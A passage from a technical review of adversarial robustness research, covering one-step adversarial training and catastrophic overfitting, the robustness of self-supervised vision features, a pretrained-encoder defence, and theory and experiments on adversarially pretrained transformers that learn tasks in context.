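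With full retraining, this stability lasted only until a perturbation size of 12/255, when catastrophic overfitting began. At 16/255, the best one-step network scored 60.13% on unattacked images and 24.45% on attacked ones, compared with 66.38% and 34.45% for seven-step training. Training only the last layer never led to collapse, even at 32/255, but accuracy under attack was then only 5%.

Zhao and Bagchi also tried RoLI on Dogs. At 4/255, the two stages with seven-step attacks gave 89.39% and 64.64%. Training only the last layer had given 91.47% and 68.96%, so stopping after the first stage would have been better on this dataset.

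### Networks without adversarial pretraining

Full retraining does not always make a network easier to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* adapted seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and one trained with labels. Attacks tailored to each image removed 60% of the networks' accuracy on average when the backbones were frozen, and 49% after full retraining. None of the networks had been adversarially trained, so they had no robustness from such training to lose, and the result does not contradict Hua and colleagues.

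The paper concludes that self-supervised features are more robust than supervised ones when frozen. Averaged over the target datasets and several attacks, the self-supervised network MoCo v3 scored 80.5% on unattacked images and 40.3% on attacked ones, while the supervised network scored 74.6% and 31.2%. But the ranking depends on the attack. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack reduced the supervised network's score from 91.4% to 42.8% and MoCo v3's from 94.7% to 33.0%. After full retraining, the supervised network scored 62.3% under this attack and MoCo v3 scored 72.0%. Iterative attacks might give quite different figures.

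John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned standard ImageNet networks on ordinary images. Their ResNet-50 reached 92.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and between 23.20% and 49.39% under iterative attacks of different strengths. These figures are hard to trust because random noise also cut accuracy to 51.15% or less, even at the weakest setting of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a grey level, which should hardly affect accuracy. A fault in the evaluation may therefore have lowered the scores.

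An attacker can also download a public network's weights and prepare perturbations without knowing the target task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier defence, Gen-AF, which raised accuracy under such attacks from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 81.99% to 68.69%.

To avoid that loss, Lei and colleagues combine two adversarially fine-tuned networks with a third trained on the user's ordinary images, and rely on whichever is more confident. Averaged over eleven kinds of self-supervised network pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images barely changed on CIFAR-10 (from 93.34% to 93.57%) and rose from 66.41% to 94.59% on SVHN. The SVHN gain probably comes from training a network on house numbers, which would help even without a defence. They also report gains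 of up to 73.86% under attack, but their attacker uses only the public network. An attacker who knew how the three networks were combined could try to target the confidence rule.

### Learning a new task from examples in the input

The linear-transformer study uses in-context learning, in which a network learns each new task from labelled examples in its input. This involves no retraining that could erode the network's robustness. The proof covers a simple family of two-class tasks.

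An input with label y, either +1 or −1, has the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

U is a random rotation that differs between tasks, while the mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for all of them. A new task is therefore a rotated version of the old ones. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The attacker changes only the query, which is the input to be classified, and leaves the labelled examples clean.
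- The largest perturbation is shorter than μ, so an attack cannot cancel the signal completely.
- The transformer uses linear attention and has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry signal.
- Training reaches the lowest possible average loss, using a smooth loss such as the logistic one.

Under these conditions, adversarial pretraining on T tasks with N examples each leaves the error under attack above the lowest possible error by an amount of order 1/√T + 1/N. Standard pretraining leaves a permanent gap when r is at least 2.

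Adversarial pretraining leaves a permanent gap of its own, in ordinary accuracy. Before rotation, the best weights for unattacked and attacked inputs are

$$w_{\text{ordinary}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the attack budget. The first rule puts heavy weight on a weak signal if it has little noise. The second does so less, because an attacker can easily reverse a weak signal.

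Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are (1, 20), and they classify 98.7% of unattacked inputs correctly. An attack of length 0.54 makes τ about 1 and reduces their accuracy to 0.5%. The robust weights are about (0.5, 0.2), and their accuracy is 86.0% without the attack and 69.2% with it. More data would not recover the 12.7 points lost on unattacked inputs, because the two objectives have different solutions. If both variances were equal, the ordinary and robust weights would point in the same direction and have the same accuracy.

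Robust prediction can also need more examples than ordinary prediction. In a high-dimensional version of the problem where the attack nearly cancels the signal, one example is enough to get close to the best ordinary accuracy, but getting equally close to the best accuracy under attack takes a number of examples proportional to the square root of the dimension.

The study tested these predictions on artificial data and photographs. For the photographs, it used six-layer transformers with standard attention and gave them 50 examples from each of two classes absent from pretraining.

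| Task | Standard pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 10 examples | 84.6 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 67.8 |
| Artificial data, 1,000 examples | 98.4 / 45.1 | 94.0 / 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4 / 27.6 | 67.0 / 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0 / 23.8 | 74.6 / 62.4 |

On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points but raised accuracy under attack by 38.6. With two classes, though, guessing gives 50%, so the Tiny ImageNet result under attack is barely better than chance. The transformers also received each photograph as 256 or 512 numbers computed by principal component analysis. The attacker changed those numbers instead of the pixels, so robustness to pixel changes remains untested.
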